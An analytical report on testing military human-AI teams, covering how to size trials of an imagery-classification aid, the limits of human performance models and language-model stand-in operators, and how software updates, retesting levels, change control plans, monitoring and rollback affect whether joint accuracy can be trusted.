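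Whether this is too much depends on what a wrong decision would cost. The National Research Council recommends adding trials as long as the reduction in risk is worth at least their cost. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the aid is bad, fielding a bad one would cost $10 million, and wrongly rejecting a good one would cost $4 million. Fielding the aid untested has an expected loss of $3 million. A trial with a 10 percent chance of passing a bad aid and a 20 percent chance of rejecting a good one reduces that to $860,000, so the trial is worth up to about $2.1 million compared with fielding the aid untested.

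Now suppose the aid is cheap and easy to withdraw, so a bad one would cost only $1 million. The expected loss is $300,000 if the service fields it untested and $590,000 if it relies on the same trial, because the trial would sometimes keep a good aid from the analysts. The objection is right in this case, and the service should use a smaller trial with a more lenient standard, or field the aid and watch the results. These numbers are invented, and officials will disagree about real ones, especially where lives are involved. The council thinks rough estimates are usually good enough, since sensible plans don't depend heavily on the exact costs.

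In practice, the budget often determines the size of a test. The National Research Council explains that if the calculated test size costs more than the program manager has set aside, the parties negotiate and usually settle on a much smaller test. It concludes that testers need "either large samples or modest goals in inference or both." A service that can afford only eight analysts can still run a useful trial if it keeps its claims modest.

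Eight analysts can reveal a large effect. On the assumptions used above, with *r* at 0.8 and 60 vehicles in each condition, a crossover with eight analysts has a 95 percent interval of about ±8 points for the aid's effect. A measured gain of 10 points would show that the aid helps, and at the requirement's 90 percent confidence it would barely show a gain of at least 5. A measured gain of 4 points would leave open whether the aid helps or harms. Eight analysts are also likely to expose common faults. If a screen confuses one analyst in four, there is a 90 percent chance that it will confuse at least one of the eight.

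Those eight can't show that the aid meets a 2-point margin, that it works in each kind of weather, or that serious errors are rare. The National Academies distinguish tests meant for learning from tests meant to confirm that a system meets its requirements. A small trial is much better suited to learning, and officials are wrong to report it as confirmation.

An honest report of a measured 10-point gain would give the number of analysts before the number of decisions. It might read: "Eight analysts from two units were 10 points more accurate with the aid. For similar analysts and footage, the average gain is probably between 2 and 18 points. The trial was too small to measure grave errors or performance at night." A commander could reasonably respond by giving the aid to those two units for daytime work and keeping the logs. Testing more analysts with and without the aid, on footage with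 known answers, would then add evidence for a decision about wider use.

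## Using models of human performance to extend live trials

Even 20 analysts can't work through every combination of light, traffic and workload that a unit will meet. A human performance model is a computer model that predicts how operators act, how long they take and where they err. It can run through thousands of conditions overnight, but its predictions depend on what its authors put into it. Four kinds could help to test an AI aid:

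| Kind of model | What goes in | What the computer simulates | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task network | Tasks, their order, and estimates of time, accuracy and mental demand | Operators working through the tasks, with chance variation | Mission time, success rate and workload |
| Cognitive architecture | General rules of memory, attention and movement, plus knowledge of the task | One person's thinking, step by step | Response times, errors, learning and forgetting |
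| Reliance model | Logs from a trial | Whether an operator accepts each AI output | Shares of correct labels kept and wrong ones corrected |
| Language model | A written role, instructions and the information an operator would see | An operator's answers and messages | Decisions and conversations |

### Task networks

The Army's task-network tool is IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool. A modeler divides a mission into tasks, assigns each to an operator, and enters how long it takes and how often people get it right. To estimate workload, the modeler also rates each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement, and the software combines the ratings when tasks overlap. The underlying theory is that tasks interfere most when they need the same mental resource. *Using IMPRINT to Translate Human Performance into System and Mission Effectiveness* (Mitchell and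 Samms, 2009) reproduces a scale on which two visual searches conflict at 0.7 to 0.9 out of 1, while searching and listening conflict at 0.2 to 0.4.

The Army used IMPRINT when it wanted a lighter tank with fewer than the usual crew of four. Modelers compared a crew of three with three ways of dividing the work between two soldiers, and concluded that a crew of two was high risk, so the Army changed the crew requirement before anyone had built the tank. The modelers had checked their work by walking through it with soldiers, which is a good way to find missing tasks but doesn't show whether real crews would be overloaded.

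A related analysis modeled a gunner watching for threats while monitoring a robotic vehicle. The modelers applied a 90 percent accuracy penalty to one of the two visual searches. If the penalty fell on watching for threats, the gunner might miss nine in ten threats, and Mitchell and Samms put the vehicle's survivability at 10 percent. A separate experiment supported their view of which task would suffer. But the survivability figure depends on the size of the penalty and assumes that every missed threat destroys the vehicle, so officials who see the figure should also see both assumptions.

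*A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) compared predictions from the IMPRINT model with the performance of six soldiers who crewed two simulated vehicles through eight missions. The predicted durations of about 3,900 radio and intercom messages correlated with the real ones at 0.649, so they accounted for about 42 percent of the variation. This is a modest result, because the researchers had given the model the number of words in each message. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted times were right on average, since it would have been the same if every prediction had been twice as long.

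The same trial couldn't test the workload predictions. The soldiers rated their workload only during pauses scheduled for other research, so there were too few ratings to match with particular combinations of tasks. Some of their errors fit the predictions, though. For example, the platoon leader missed a map position given over the radio because he was already looking for another one. A service that wants to validate a workload model has to plan the live trial so that soldiers rate their workload during the predicted overloads.

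### Cognitive architectures

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, simulates thinking in more detail. It combines a memory for facts with if-then rules that each take about a twentieth of a second to apply. It also has separate modules for seeing and for moving the hands. The modeler adds what the operator knows about the task.

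In ACT-R, a memory gets stronger with each exposure and fades with time. In the standard version, an exposure *t* hours ago contributes *t* to the power −0.5 to the memory's strength, so one lesson an hour ago counts as much as four lessons 16 hours ago. A modeler could use this rule to estimate how soon an analyst will forget that the imagery aid fails at night, and when she needs a refresher.

Researchers have matched ACT-R to many laboratory results on memory, arithmetic and doing two things at once, but they often tune some of its settings to the data they are explaining. A good fit after tuning is weaker evidence than a correct prediction. ACT-R also normally works from a description of what is on the screen rather than the picture itself. It therefore can't show that people mistake a muddy bus for an army truck, so testers would have to measure such mistakes first.

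### Reliance models

To build a reliance model, testers use a trial's logs of the AI's labels and the analysts' final answers to estimate how the chance of accepting a label changes with the light, the workload or the confidence that the AI displays. Suppose analysts accept 70 percent of labels shown with 60 percent confidence and 95 percent of labels shown with 90 percent confidence. A logistic model, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, would predict that they accept about 87 percent of labels shown with 75 percent confidence.

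Fitting such a model separately to the AI's correct and wrong labels gives *k* and *c* for each condition, and the earlier formula turns these into joint accuracy. But simulating 10,000 analysts from a model fitted to eight people doesn't make the result more certain, because any error in the model's estimate of how analysts vary will affect all 10,000.

Some studies assume a rule for when people rely on an aid instead of fitting one to data. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tests an aid for people who investigate alerts on computer networks. Its three simulated analysts accept a suggestion only if their own confidence is below a fixed level, 0.6 in some runs and 0.9 in others. The results show what the aid could achieve if people behaved this way. However, tired operators in the undersea search experiment grew more confident in their false alarms, so a rule based on confidence may fail when an operator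 most needs help.

### Roadside bombs and the choice of arrangement

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) uses a simulation to examine how much the arrangement of people and AI matters if the AI stays the same. An unmanned vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of which contain bombs. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and a person or an AI then chooses the route. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more across terrains.

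They compared a person alone and an AI alone with several ways of combining the two. For classification, the combinations followed these rules:

| Arrangement | Rule in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Human-AI team | Each classifies the terrain on which it has done better in the past |
| AI on the loop | The AI overrules the person if they disagree and its confidence is more than 10 points higher |
| Human along the loop | The AI passes cases below a fixed confidence level to the person |
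| AI along the loop | The person can pass cases to the AI, and has a level of "paranoia" that rises with each road in a row marked clear |
| Human approver | The person approves the AI's answer if its confidence is above a threshold, which falls after each correct answer and rises 20 percent after the vehicle meets a bomb |

Changing only the arrangement significantly changed the results, and combinations didn't always perform at a level between the person alone and the AI alone. A larger map with the same density of bombs also greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others, so a service that compared arrangements on one small map could choose the wrong one for a larger area.

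Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* gives clearer figures for a simpler version of the simulation. The AI takes one minute to assess a road, and a person takes 30. Driving a road takes 20 minutes, and clearing a mine adds 40. A human approver takes five minutes to decide whether to accept the AI's assessments, and reassigns a road if the AI's confidence is no better than 50/50.

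| | AI alone | AI with human approver | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 75.6 minutes | 101.8 minutes | 212 minutes |
| Average mines hit | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The approver looks like a good compromise, but the presentation's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives 137 minutes for humans alone, which would cut the approver's advantage over them from 110 minutes to 35. It also reports that the AI alone hit one mine in 18.4 percent of runs and two in 1.6 percent, an average of about 0.22 mines per run instead of 0.26. The simulated humans also never hit a mine, and no service should expect that of real ones.

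The trust rules in the 2025 version are also assumptions. If the approver's threshold is 0.70, a 20 percent rise after a bomb takes it to 0.84, while a 10 percent rise takes it to only 0.77. If the AI's confidence on the next four roads is between 0.77 and 0.84, the approver would send all four to a person under the first rule and none under the second. At 30 minutes per road, the difference is two hours. The related dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust. It recommends using such simulations to decide which arrangements to test with people, which is reasonable. But a service can't use the simulation to choose which arrangement to field, because nobody has shown that soldiers' trust changes in this way.

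### Predicting, testing and refitting

Suppose the program office wants to know how many video feeds one analyst can watch with the imagery aid at its lower cut-off. The team gets 93 vehicles in 100 right if she checks every alert and 84 if she checks none. A modeler assumes that each feed produces two alerts a minute in heavy traffic, that each check takes 12 seconds, and that she checks as many alerts as time allows.

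| Feeds | Checking time needed per minute | Alerts checked | Predicted right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 seconds | All | 93 |
| 2 | 48 seconds | All | 93 |
| 3 | 72 seconds | 83% | 91.5 |
| 4 | 96 seconds | 63% | About 90 |

Under this simple model, an analyst with three feeds can't check every alert at that pace, and she would also have radio calls and reports to handle. The model can also help decide which workloads to test live, since comparing one feed with two would probably reveal little.

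The office therefore tests the analysts with two feeds and with four. They score 93 with two, as predicted, but 84 instead of 90 with four. According to the logs, they stopped checking alerts altogether once they fell behind. The model couldn't have predicted this, because its author had assumed that analysts would always check as many alerts as they could.

The modeler adds a rule that analysts give up above a certain load. The trial doesn't show whether three feeds are above or below that load, so the new model predicts either 91.5 or 84 for three feeds. Interpolating between the results for two and four feeds would give 88.5, which may be wrong in either case. Interpolation is reasonable only where behavior changes gradually, so the next live trial should use three feeds.

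Testers can also use models to study events that are too rare or dangerous to stage live. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) notes that operational testers commonly use simulation when a live test would be unsafe, infeasible or too expensive. Before the second Patriot shootdown, a simulation that ran the real launcher software could have shown that an order to get "ready" in automatic mode would fire a missile. A simulation built on the officer's mistaken belief that "ready" only meant "prepare" would not have shown this. Once a model has revealed a dangerous combination of conditions, testers can stage it safely with real crews in a simulator. They shouldn't use the model to claim that the accident will happen only once in 20,000 flights, because that figure would depend on guesses about how often people err.

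### What defense rules require of a model

Under American law, an assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation isn't an operational test. But model results can add to the live evidence if they meet the rules in the Department of Defense's binding manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). Verification checks that a model does what its designers intended. Validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that purpose, which the service's test agency makes for operational tests.

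The test agency has to set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Testers then compare the model with live data from matching conditions and justify the amount of data with a method such as a power analysis. They may not validate a model with the data used to create, fit or train it. In the example, the modeler wrote the new rule about giving up to explain the four-feed result, so that result can't validate the rule, but a new trial with three feeds could.

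The manual also tells testers to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation, and a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions. A model the agency has accredited for daytime work with two feeds isn't evidence about four feeds at night. These rules cover models of "a system, entity, environment, phenomenon, or process" used in place of required live data. That definition is broad enough to include models of human performance, though the manual doesn't mention them by name.

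For reliance models, the Department of Defense guidebook covers useful checks that compare predicted probabilities with yes-or-no results. If a model predicts that analysts have an 80 percent chance of being right on each of 50 vehicles, they should get about 40 right. Testers should also check whether the model predicts lower chances for the vehicles that analysts get wrong, because a model that predicts 85 percent for every vehicle could be right on average and still be useless for finding the difficult ones.

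Testers also have to validate the combination of analyst and AI. In older guidance, DOT&E put more weight on showing that the parts and the environment together represent the real system than on validating every part. Teams A and B show why, since their parts are equally accurate but their scores differ widely. Models of human performance can also be weak at representing individual differences. The U.S. Army has acknowledged deficiencies in how its models represent soldiers, and set out to build a framework in which modelers can configure each soldier separately.

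The assumptions in even a carefully written model can determine its conclusion. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates layers of software that detect attacks on a network, with a human reviewer who confirms 90 percent of the real attacks she reviews. Its formula for the whole system counts an attack as detected only if the software detects it and the reviewer does not dismiss it. The reviewer therefore cannot find attacks that the software missed, and more review can only lower the share of attacks detected. The only benefit she can have in the model is to reduce false alarms. The paper fairly calls its simulation a proof of concept, but the simulation is not evidence about what human reviewers contribute.

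A simulation shows only what follows from its rules. Some consequences, such as the effect of map size in the bomb simulation, aren't obvious beforehand, even to the people who wrote the rules. But if people respond in a way that nobody wrote into the rules, only a live trial will show it.

### Language models as stand-in operators

A language model might avoid this problem, because nobody has to write a rule for each response. The research institute SRI uses language models in simulations to compare many possible human-machine teams, and constrains them with a shared "doctrine" to make them more predictable. According to SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams*, this seems to be a better way to design such teams. However, SRI is judging its own method, and designing a team is a less demanding use than deciding whether to accept one.

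A language model can stand in for operators in a trial only if it makes the mistakes that people make, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had language models play the participants in well-known experiments. The models reproduced several of the human results, but some gave unrealistically accurate answers to general knowledge questions. Using such a model in a trial would overstate how well an aid's operators perform.

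Training a model on human data helps it predict human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models. This is encouraging, but most of those experiments were simple laboratory tasks, and a military service has far less data on its own analysts.

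The most relevant evidence comes from the British medical trial described earlier, in which people did much worse with language models than the models did alone. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated users, but these didn't predict the failures of real users. A military service that tests a planning assistant only with simulated officers could miss the same kind of failure.

None of this work tested whether a language model reproduces the errors of trained military operators using an aid. A model standing in for an operator may also share blind spots with the product if both come from similar models, and then accept a mistake that an officer would catch. In September 2025 Matthew Kuan Johnson, the Pentagon's responsible AI chief, said that language models bring methodological risks if used as "evaluation surrogates", although his office uses them to score AI benchmarks, according to SERC's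 *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026).

Language models are still useful for rehearsals. They can send a planning assistant hundreds of differently worded questions before any officer takes part, and some of the faults they expose will be real. If a service wants to use them for more than that, it should give them cases that real operators have already judged and compare the models' *k* and *c* with the operators' in each condition. Matching overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model can get as many cases right as an analyst but misjudge different vehicles.

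## Keeping acceptance valid when the software changes

The requirement for the imagery aid names version 4.2, but the company could easily finish version 4.3 before the trial of 4.2 ends. The reader study described earlier has two rounds of viewing at least four weeks apart, so it takes more than five weeks even if the footage and analysts are ready on the first day. A service would always be using old software if it repeated the whole trial for every update, but without any repeat it would soon be relying on a score for a product it no longer uses.

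### The 30-day rule

Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he directed the AI office to arrange a schedule with vendors that makes it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". The rule is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models that companies sell, so it probably doesn't cover a specialized imagery classifier. It requires only the ability to deploy within 30 days, but Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry, in their War on the Rocks commentary, read it as requiring adoption by then, and an official under pressure might do the same.

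The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they hold up experiments and fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The board can't waive the law that keeps a major program in low-rate production until its operational test report is done. But it could probably waive the plan for evaluating human-machine teaming that Manual 5000.101 requires, because the manual is department policy, as well as any threshold for joint human-machine performance that a service had written for itself.

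Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race and believes "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Delay does have risks. If an update would make analysts five percentage points more accurate and a unit classifies 500 vehicles a day, each month of waiting means about 750 more wrong reports.

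The strategy also calls for giving operators AI tools and collecting their feedback within days, and for basing future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Joint results would be a good measure of impact. Usage is a worse measure, because people may rely heavily on a tool that makes them less accurate.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal", but object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month demand and called for reliable, controllable AI, but named no office and directed no money to ensure this. The department then missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It has also cleared eight vendors for its most highly classified networks, up from one, so an update could now mean switching to another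 company's model.

A strong argument against haste is that it can defeat its own purpose. If nobody has identified where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then work around it.

### How a better model can lower the team's score

Team B scored 96 because its analyst accepted the AI's 80 daytime labels, which were all correct, and judged the 20 night images herself, getting 16 right. Suppose version 4.3 labels 75 of the 80 daytime images and 19 of the 20 night images correctly. The AI's own accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent. But if the analyst keeps working the same way, she accepts five wrong daytime labels and still gets 16 night images right, so the team's score falls to 91.

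She could do better by changing her habits, but only if someone tells her where the new errors are. Suppose all five occur among ten vehicles in dusty images:

| Model | What the analyst does | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Accepts day labels, judges night images herself | 96 |
| New | Keeps the same habits | 91 |
| New | Accepts every label | 94 |
| New | Judges only the dusty images herself | 97 |

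If the analyst simply learns to trust the new model, the team still performs worse than it did before the update, and it will perform better only if she learns about the dust.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of updates with a web game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also ask the computer for the right answer, which earned them nothing. A worker who always accepted Marvin's advice would break even on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

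After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Workers did better than before when the update added no new kinds of error, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. When Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, workers had to learn its weaknesses again, and they did worse than those whose Marvin had never improved.

The game was artificial, and nobody could become skilled at the task itself because the researchers had set the right answers at random. But the workers saw the result of each decision immediately, so they could relearn fairly quickly. An analyst who rarely finds out whether she was right might keep her old habits much longer.

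To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new classifier was better overall in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Most product updates are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in training data, so their scores may be higher.

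A company can train for compatibility by minimizing

L + λ·D

Here *L* is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those cases get. In the experiments, a moderate λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a high λ could reduce accuracy noticeably. A program office could reasonably ask its vendor to try this.

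A high compatibility score isn't enough to protect the team, though. If the new imagery model keeps all ten night images that the old one got right, the two models compare like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 85 | 5 |
| Old model wrong | 9 | 1 |

The compatibility score is 85 out of 90, or 0.94, yet the team loses five points because all five new errors fall where the analyst doesn't check. If another update had the same accuracy and compatibility score but made its five new errors at night, the team would still score 96, because the analyst ignores the night labels. Testers should therefore use the logs to identify the conditions in which analysts rely on the labels, and calculate compatibility separately for those conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe a stricter version, "local" compatibility, which allows no new errors on cases where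 the user trusts the AI.

### Whether users notice

Analysts may not notice when the software changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied people who used face recognition to identify subjects of historical photographs. In an online experiment, each participant worked on eight photographs while the software switched between a 2017 and a 2021 model without notice. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo site could switch models themselves. People had difficulty noticing the changes and formed conflicting theories about how the models behaved.

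*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that even a simple notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure. Such a notice would not be enough for the imagery aid, because an analyst who learns only that version 4.3 is "more accurate" has no reason to start checking dusty images.

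### How much of an old result carries over

If both versions give a vehicle the same label on the same screen, the analyst sees the same thing as before, and the old joint result should still hold for that vehicle. In the example, the two versions label 14 of 100 images differently. With her usual habits, the analyst gets about 84 of the other 86 right, so testers can say before any new trial that the team's new score will be between about 84 and 98.

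More generally, if analysts treat the unchanged labels as they did before, an update can't move joint accuracy by more than the share of labels it changes. A service that can tolerate a one-point loss could accept, without another joint trial, an update that changes 1 percent of labels. But it should count military vehicles separately, because if one vehicle in five is military, 1 percent of all labels could be 5 percent of the military ones.

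The reasoning fails if an update affects how analysts treat the labels that stayed the same. A few glaring mistakes on ordinary trucks could make an analyst doubt every label. A change in the confidence figures on her screen could do the same, even if the labels don't change.

Other parts of an old trial keep their value to different degrees:

- The unaided baseline carries over best, because the aid plays no part in it. But analysts leave, enemies change their methods, and people who have used an aid for a year may have lost some of their unaided skill.
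- Estimates of how much analysts differ are still useful for planning the size of the next trial.
- Results on speed and workload carry over tentatively if the screen, the task and the pace of the labels stay the same.
- Results on rare, grave errors need the most care. Testers should run every staged case through the new software and repeat it with crews wherever the output changes.

When the language model behind a planning assistant is replaced, very little of the earlier acceptance evidence still applies. The new model will word nearly every answer differently, and an officer's next question depends on the last answer, so replaying old conversations doesn't show how new ones would go. Each new model probably needs at least a short trial with officers.

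### Four levels of retesting

A service could match the amount of retesting to what has changed. The times and limits in this example are illustrative:

| Test | Trigger | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Every new build | Hours |
| Error comparison | Any change in the labels or confidence figures on stored footage | A day |
| Panel trial | More than 2 percent of labels change in any named condition or among military vehicles, or the predicted joint score falls by more than a point | Two weeks |
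| Full trial | A change in the task, interface or authority, or in the operators or their workload | Two months or more |

The automated tests run each build on stored footage that the company has never seen and check recall, false alarms and speed in each condition against the contract's minimums. Even a build that only fixes a bug should be tested, since a small change in how the software compresses video could alter the labels. A build that fails goes back to the company, while one that passes still has to go through the error comparison.

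In the error comparison, testers count the cases the update fixed and the cases it broke, then apply the analysts' logged habits to the new labels. This predicts a score of 91 for Team B. The service would learn this within a day, before any analyst had used version 4.3. It could then reject the update, ask for a more compatible one, or write new training and try it on the panel.

The panel is a standing group of analysts who already use the current version. Suppose 12 of them each judge 60 vehicles with the old version and 60 with the new one. On the assumptions used earlier to size trials, the 95 percent interval for the difference would be about ±6 points, so the panel could easily miss a five-point loss. Testers can make a loss easier to detect by concentrating on the conditions in which the software's error rate changed. On dusty footage alone, analysts who accept every label would go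 from all correct to half correct, and 12 people are enough to detect that drop. The testers then weight the results to match the normal mix of footage.

Panel members should get the same notice and training that units will get. The testers should look separately at the panel's first shift with the update, when old habits are strongest. Some members should rotate out every few months, because people who test updates regularly will start looking for changes that an ordinary analyst would miss.

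A full trial is necessary when the job is no longer the one the old trial tested. Moving from labeling vehicles to searching for them changes the task, and redesigning the screen changes the interface. Letting the aid remove every vehicle it labels "civilian" from the analyst's queue changes the aid's authority, even if the model is the same, because the analyst can't correct a miss if she never sees the vehicle. A service should also run a full trial if it still wants the update after poor or unclear results from the panel.

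The automated tests, the error comparison and the panel trial can fit within 30 days, so a service could meet Hegseth's deadline for most updates that leave the operator's job unchanged. It couldn't meet the deadline for a new model that also takes over part of the operator's work, which is when a full trial matters most.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators had to solve a similar problem, because companies want to improve AI devices after the sale. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, the agency describes how a company can get approval for future changes along with the original product. A change control plan has three parts. For the imagery aid, they might look like this:

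| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on new footage of vehicles in snow, with the same labels, cut-off and screen |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests and pass marks for each change |
| Impact assessment | A risk that analysts' knowledge of the AI's errors goes out of date, and training to reduce it |

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the company can make the changes it describes without another application, but Healthcare Dive notes that the changes must stay within the device's intended use. Failing to meet the plan's performance criteria counts as a departure from the plan. Departures generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the agency can take legal action, including seizure. A military service could get a similar effect from a contract that withholds payment for any update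 outside the plan.

The plan has to describe specific changes, which limits its use for frontier models. The imagery company can say what footage it will add next year, but a program office can't describe how a language model that nobody has built yet will differ from the current one. It can only agree on the tests the model will have to pass.

Another FDA rule would help prevent a gradual decline. Companies get many new devices cleared by comparing them with older ones. If the older device had a change control plan, the company must use the version from before any changes were made under that plan. A service should likewise compare each update with the last version that went through a full trial. Suppose it allows a two-point loss and compares each update only with the one before. Five updates that each lowered the analysts' performance by 1.5 points would all pass, for a total loss of 7.5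 points.

The Department of Defense manual requires the program manager to write criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding. The test strategy must also list the measures to recheck when sensors, data or threats change, and include a plan for monitoring the system. The manual suggests no trigger values, and its examples cover changes in the system and its surroundings but not the habits operators formed with the previous version. A program office could therefore comply with triggers based only on the model's accuracy, and version 4.3 would not set them off because its accuracy went up.

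The FDA approves a company's plan before the company can use it, but a military program office writes its own triggers for retesting, often without outside review. The office should at least set these triggers before the first version goes to units, when nobody yet knows which updates will be inconvenient to test.

### Monitoring when the right answer comes late or never

The Department of Defense also tells test organizations to support monitoring after fielding and timely detection of "data drift", a change in the data that a system receives. For the imagery aid, software could detect, without knowing the correct labels, that a unit's images have become dustier or that the share of "military" labels has risen from 18 to 30 percent. But the rise could mean either that the AI has started to mislabel buses as military or that an armored brigade has arrived.

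Monitoring how often the analyst overrules the AI can be misleading. If Team B's analyst makes mistakes independently of the AI, she disagrees with the old model on about 10 of the 20 night images. With version 4.3 and the same habits, she disagrees on about 5. The program office would see overrides fall by half after the update and might conclude that analysts trust the aid more, even though the team's score had dropped from 96 to 91.

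The service therefore needs to know the correct classification of some vehicles. One way to find out is a random audit, in which a second sensor or a panel of experts checks a sample of vehicles. The sample must include vehicles that analysts reported as civilian. Suppose the unit classifies 500 vehicles a day and audits 20 of them, and testers investigate whenever the week's 140 audited vehicles include 11 or more errors. If errors are independent, a team that is still 96 percent accurate triggers an investigation about one week in 40, and a team that has fallen to 91 percent triggers one in about 72 percent of weeks.

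The delay matters as much as the size of the sample. If the right answers take three weeks to arrive, the unit will have used the worse version for four weeks before the first alarm, which at 500 vehicles a day means about 700 extra errors. A service can limit the harm by giving the update to one or two units first while the others keep the old version. Comparing the two groups also helps to identify the cause of the errors, because a new enemy decoy should affect both groups, while a bad update affects only the group that has it.

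The service never learns the correct label for some vehicles, especially those that drive away. To cover such cases, it can insert exercise footage with known answers into ordinary shifts. The current version of the aid labels this footage live, and the service can then use the logs to count how many correct labels analysts keep and how many wrong ones they catch. The software must block any report on an inserted vehicle before it leaves the analyst's desk, since someone could otherwise act on it. The service also has to keep filming new exercises, because old footage won't contain the enemy's latest tricks.

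### Going back to the old version

The manual's monitoring provisions include the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. A unit commander should be able to do this immediately, without first proving that the update caused the problem. The test agency should decide whether to restore the new version, because a program office with a schedule to keep may want to restore it too soon.

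But returning to the old version is also an update. Suppose analysts have spent two months with version 4.3 and learned to accept its night labels and judge dusty images themselves. If the old model is restored overnight and they keep those habits, they get 70 of the clear daytime images right, 8 of the 10 dusty ones and only 10 of the 20 night ones. The team scores 88, eight points below its score when the service accepted that same model. Analysts therefore need a briefing on the old version's weaknesses before they use it again, or at least an on-screen warning at night.

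Turning off an imagery aid's labels is the safer mode, but it works only if analysts can still do the job without them. Units should schedule some unaided shifts to maintain that skill and to check whether the old baseline is still accurate.

A service can return to an earlier version only if that version is still available. The imagery aid may run on the unit's own computers, but a vendor that hosts a language model can withdraw it when a newer one comes out. The contract should require the vendor to keep the last accepted version available until its replacement has passed the necessary tests and units have used it for a few months.
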